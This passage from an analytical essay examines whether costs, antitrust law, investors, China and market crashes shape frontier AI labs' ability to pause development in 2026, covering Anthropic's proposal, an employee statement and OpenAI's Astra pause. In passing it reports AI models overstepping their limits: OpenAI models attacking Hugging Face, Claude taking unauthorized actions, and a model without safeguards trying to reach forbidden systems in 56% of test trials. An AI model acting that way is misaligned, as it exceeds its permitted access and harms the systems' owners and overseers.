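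Even before it lists, a lab has to consider the investors who will set its share price. Heath (2026) thought the market would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had paused its training as a public company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, although another investor defended the warnings as credible.

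### Research is harder to inspect than chips

Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably count a lab's chips. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips were doing. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

Better algorithms are harder still to detect, and finding them can cost too little for an inspector to notice at a company that spends billions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which its AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen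 the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

A limit on the size of training runs would therefore leave a lab free to use its AI researchers to improve efficiency. Tight budgets would hardly discourage this, because it costs far less than the amount at which a lab would stop. A limit on all R&D compute would restrict more of this work, since many improvements still need large experiments. But inspectors would then have to distinguish research from running models for customers on the same chips, which is harder because a growing share of research is also inference.

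### When an agreement looks like a cartel

US competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on limiting what they produce. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who supports preparing for a slowdown, listed antitrust among its difficulties. A good motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an engineers' agreement not to bid against each other on price.

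Tight budgets would make the legal problem worse. If labs agreed to slow down when they could barely pay for their next models, a court could reasonably suspect them of protecting their profits. The labs would be legally safer if a government ordered or supervised the slowdown.

In September 2026, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California nevertheless called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. The labs would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would check that they kept to it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues argued that AI was advancing faster than governments could act. Their statement does not mention competition law.

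### What happens when spending resumes?

Slowing down now could lead to a jump later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers what would happen if a policy limited training compute for some years. Rapid progress would follow only if labs could catch up with where they would have been, and if the limit ended suddenly or labs got around it. AI Impacts expects labs could catch up only partly. A lab that skipped several steps would miss the lessons, revenue and talent that each model provides for developing the next.

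The size of the overhang depends partly on why the labs stopped. If the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year, a two-year halt would leave them 25 times smaller than on the old trend. A lab with plenty of money could buy or reassign enough chips to close much of that gap soon after the agreement ended. At the recent rate of improvement in chips, a lab with a flat budget could afford only about 2.2 times as much computing as before. Tight budgets therefore make a sudden jump less likely, as long as they stay tight.

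Budgets may not stay tight, because labs could save money during a pause and investors might return once it ended. Data centres already under construction would open during the pause. Labs would use them to serve customers, but could later switch many of the chips to training. AI Impacts suggests raising a limit on training gradually instead of letting it expire on one date, which would make any sudden increase in training smaller.

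### Anthropic's June proposal

In its proposal, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that safety research and social institutions could keep up. It expected to slow down or pause too if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that outsiders could verify.

Such a pause would work only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and agreed in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic said one lab could pause immediately, but thought this would accomplish much less because it would only change which lab was in front.

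Anthropic asked for the means to slow down later, but some readers thought it wanted labs to slow down at once. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the request that way and points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its stock market listing only days earlier. The timing invites suspicion, but Anthropic promised nothing that would reduce its spending before a slowdown.

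If Anthropic meant what it wrote, it would hold back as long as its rivals did. Labs behave this way in the middle range of the game, where trust is enough. But Anthropic gave up nothing by making the promise while no means of verification existed, so the promise is weak evidence about what it would do.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling how fast AI advances once it does much of its own development. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many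 of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The number soon reached 1,224, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). He quotes a count by company from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
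|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

A larger share of senior people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Mowshowitz found xAI's absence conspicuous, which matters because a single lab outside an agreement could undo it.

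Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement understated the danger. He objected to its call for time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, because he doubts that either could contain a self-improving AI. Mowshowitz defended the cautious wording because it won signatures from people who would not have signed anything stronger.

The employees who signed wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That would be false if scaling had become so expensive that each lab preferred to hold back whatever its rivals did, so their account implies that budgets had not yet stopped the labs from racing.

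### OpenAI pauses work on Astra

OpenAI was the first to slow a particular model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Its safety policy calls a model critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security rules.

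Anthropic took the opposite position a week later. It wrote in a risk report that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It was already using its unreleased Model 2 heavily within the company. One analyst told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that Anthropic would most likely reach human-level AI first if it alone kept going.

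OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It had also extended its monitoring, which used about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

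The two labs differed less than they seemed to. On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, after three incidents it had made public in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that most of this training had resumed by the time of the disclosure.

OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model, GPT-6 Astra, was critical but judged the new safeguards strong enough for release. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

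The labs paused separately that August, and Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that no formal agreement bound them. That two rivals stopped some of their training within weeks of each other is modest evidence that labs can slow down when they share a fear. It is weaker evidence about a long slowdown, because a pause of a few weeks gives a rival little time to pull ahead.

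### Was cost a reason?

Neither the companies' published explanations of these steps nor the employees' statement gives cost as a motive. The employees wanted time to deal with risks. Anthropic's June article mentions expensive investment only in a scenario where a shortage of chips or electricity slows AI down without anyone choosing it. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", so the expense was a result of the pause.

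Companies preparing to sell shares are unlikely to announce that they have run short of money, so their silence is little evidence that they have enough. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether Amodei's call in September for all AI companies, including his own, to slow down was a safety pause or a strategic retreat.

The labs did not act much like companies trying to save money. A short pause saves almost nothing, because a lab still has to pay for the chips it has rented. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. If the two-week pause left a tenth of its chips idle, the company still paid about $190 million for them. A lab that wanted to save money would sign fewer contracts for the following years and would have no reason to restart its largest run ten days after announcing the pause.

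Commercial motives could still have limited how long the labs waited. Fortune (2026) describes both labs as competing to look careful before their listings without slowing so much that customers would leave. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the safety group Fathom, told Axios that the length of such pauses would depend partly on market pressure. He also thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused, a drawback of racing that does not appear in budgets.

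### Would China have to agree?

Most proposals for a slowdown include China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had made its models safe enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. By December Amodei said the United States should pause only if China did too. He called the chances "very low" but thought "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

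Tight budgets at American labs would not ensure that Chinese labs also slowed down. Chinese labs can copy much of what the leaders do, so catching up costs them less than leading costs OpenAI or Anthropic. If rising costs persuaded the leaders to hold back, the followers could still be willing to scale.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side announced a limit on training. The incident channel could build some of the trust a limit would need, but it would not let either country check what the other was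 training.

American labs have not agreed on a limit among themselves either. In December OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring AI progress but not on when it should slow, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

### What would a market crash change?

A market crash would tighten budgets faster than rising costs could. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 essay, argues that a crash would give campaigners their best chance to restrict AI companies, because labs short of money would struggle to fight new rules, journalists would turn against the labs, and the public would be angry about the waste.

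The same essay concedes that a crash would discredit warnings about powerful AI, and that people would ridicule anyone who still called it dangerous. It proposes building a broader movement around harms that people already feel. Such a movement could win rules on data centres or on replacing workers, but campaigners who play down the danger of powerful AI would find it harder to win a limit on training. A crash would also leave donors who hold AI shares with less to give to safety research.

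Commenters on the essay doubted that a crash would delay AI much. Labs can cut research and training at short notice, but data centres need years of use to pay for themselves, so computing would become cheap for whoever was still training models. Richer companies would buy failing labs, and researchers freed from the pressure to release products might find more efficient methods. One commenter, however, described a downward spiral in which slower progress drives investors away and the lack of money slows progress further.

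In the two-lab game, if a crash halves everything the labs can win or lose but leaves the cost of scaling at 40, the two limits fall to 25 and 35, and both labs hold back. If the price of computing also halves, the cost falls to 20 and both labs scale, as they did before the crash. A crash therefore eases the race only if it reduces the value of winning by a larger proportion than the price of chips.

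The fall in tech stocks in November 2026 was too small to settle the argument, and it can't show whether a crash leads to regulation, because the fear of regulation came before the largest drop. It does show which companies suffer first. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and carries heavy debts, fell 12% in a day, and that the cost of insuring against its default reached a record. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

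Anthropic listed its shares two weeks later and raised $81 billion. So a moderate crash may tighten budgets mainly for weaker companies, and the labs that can still raise money would have the least reason to accept a slowdown.
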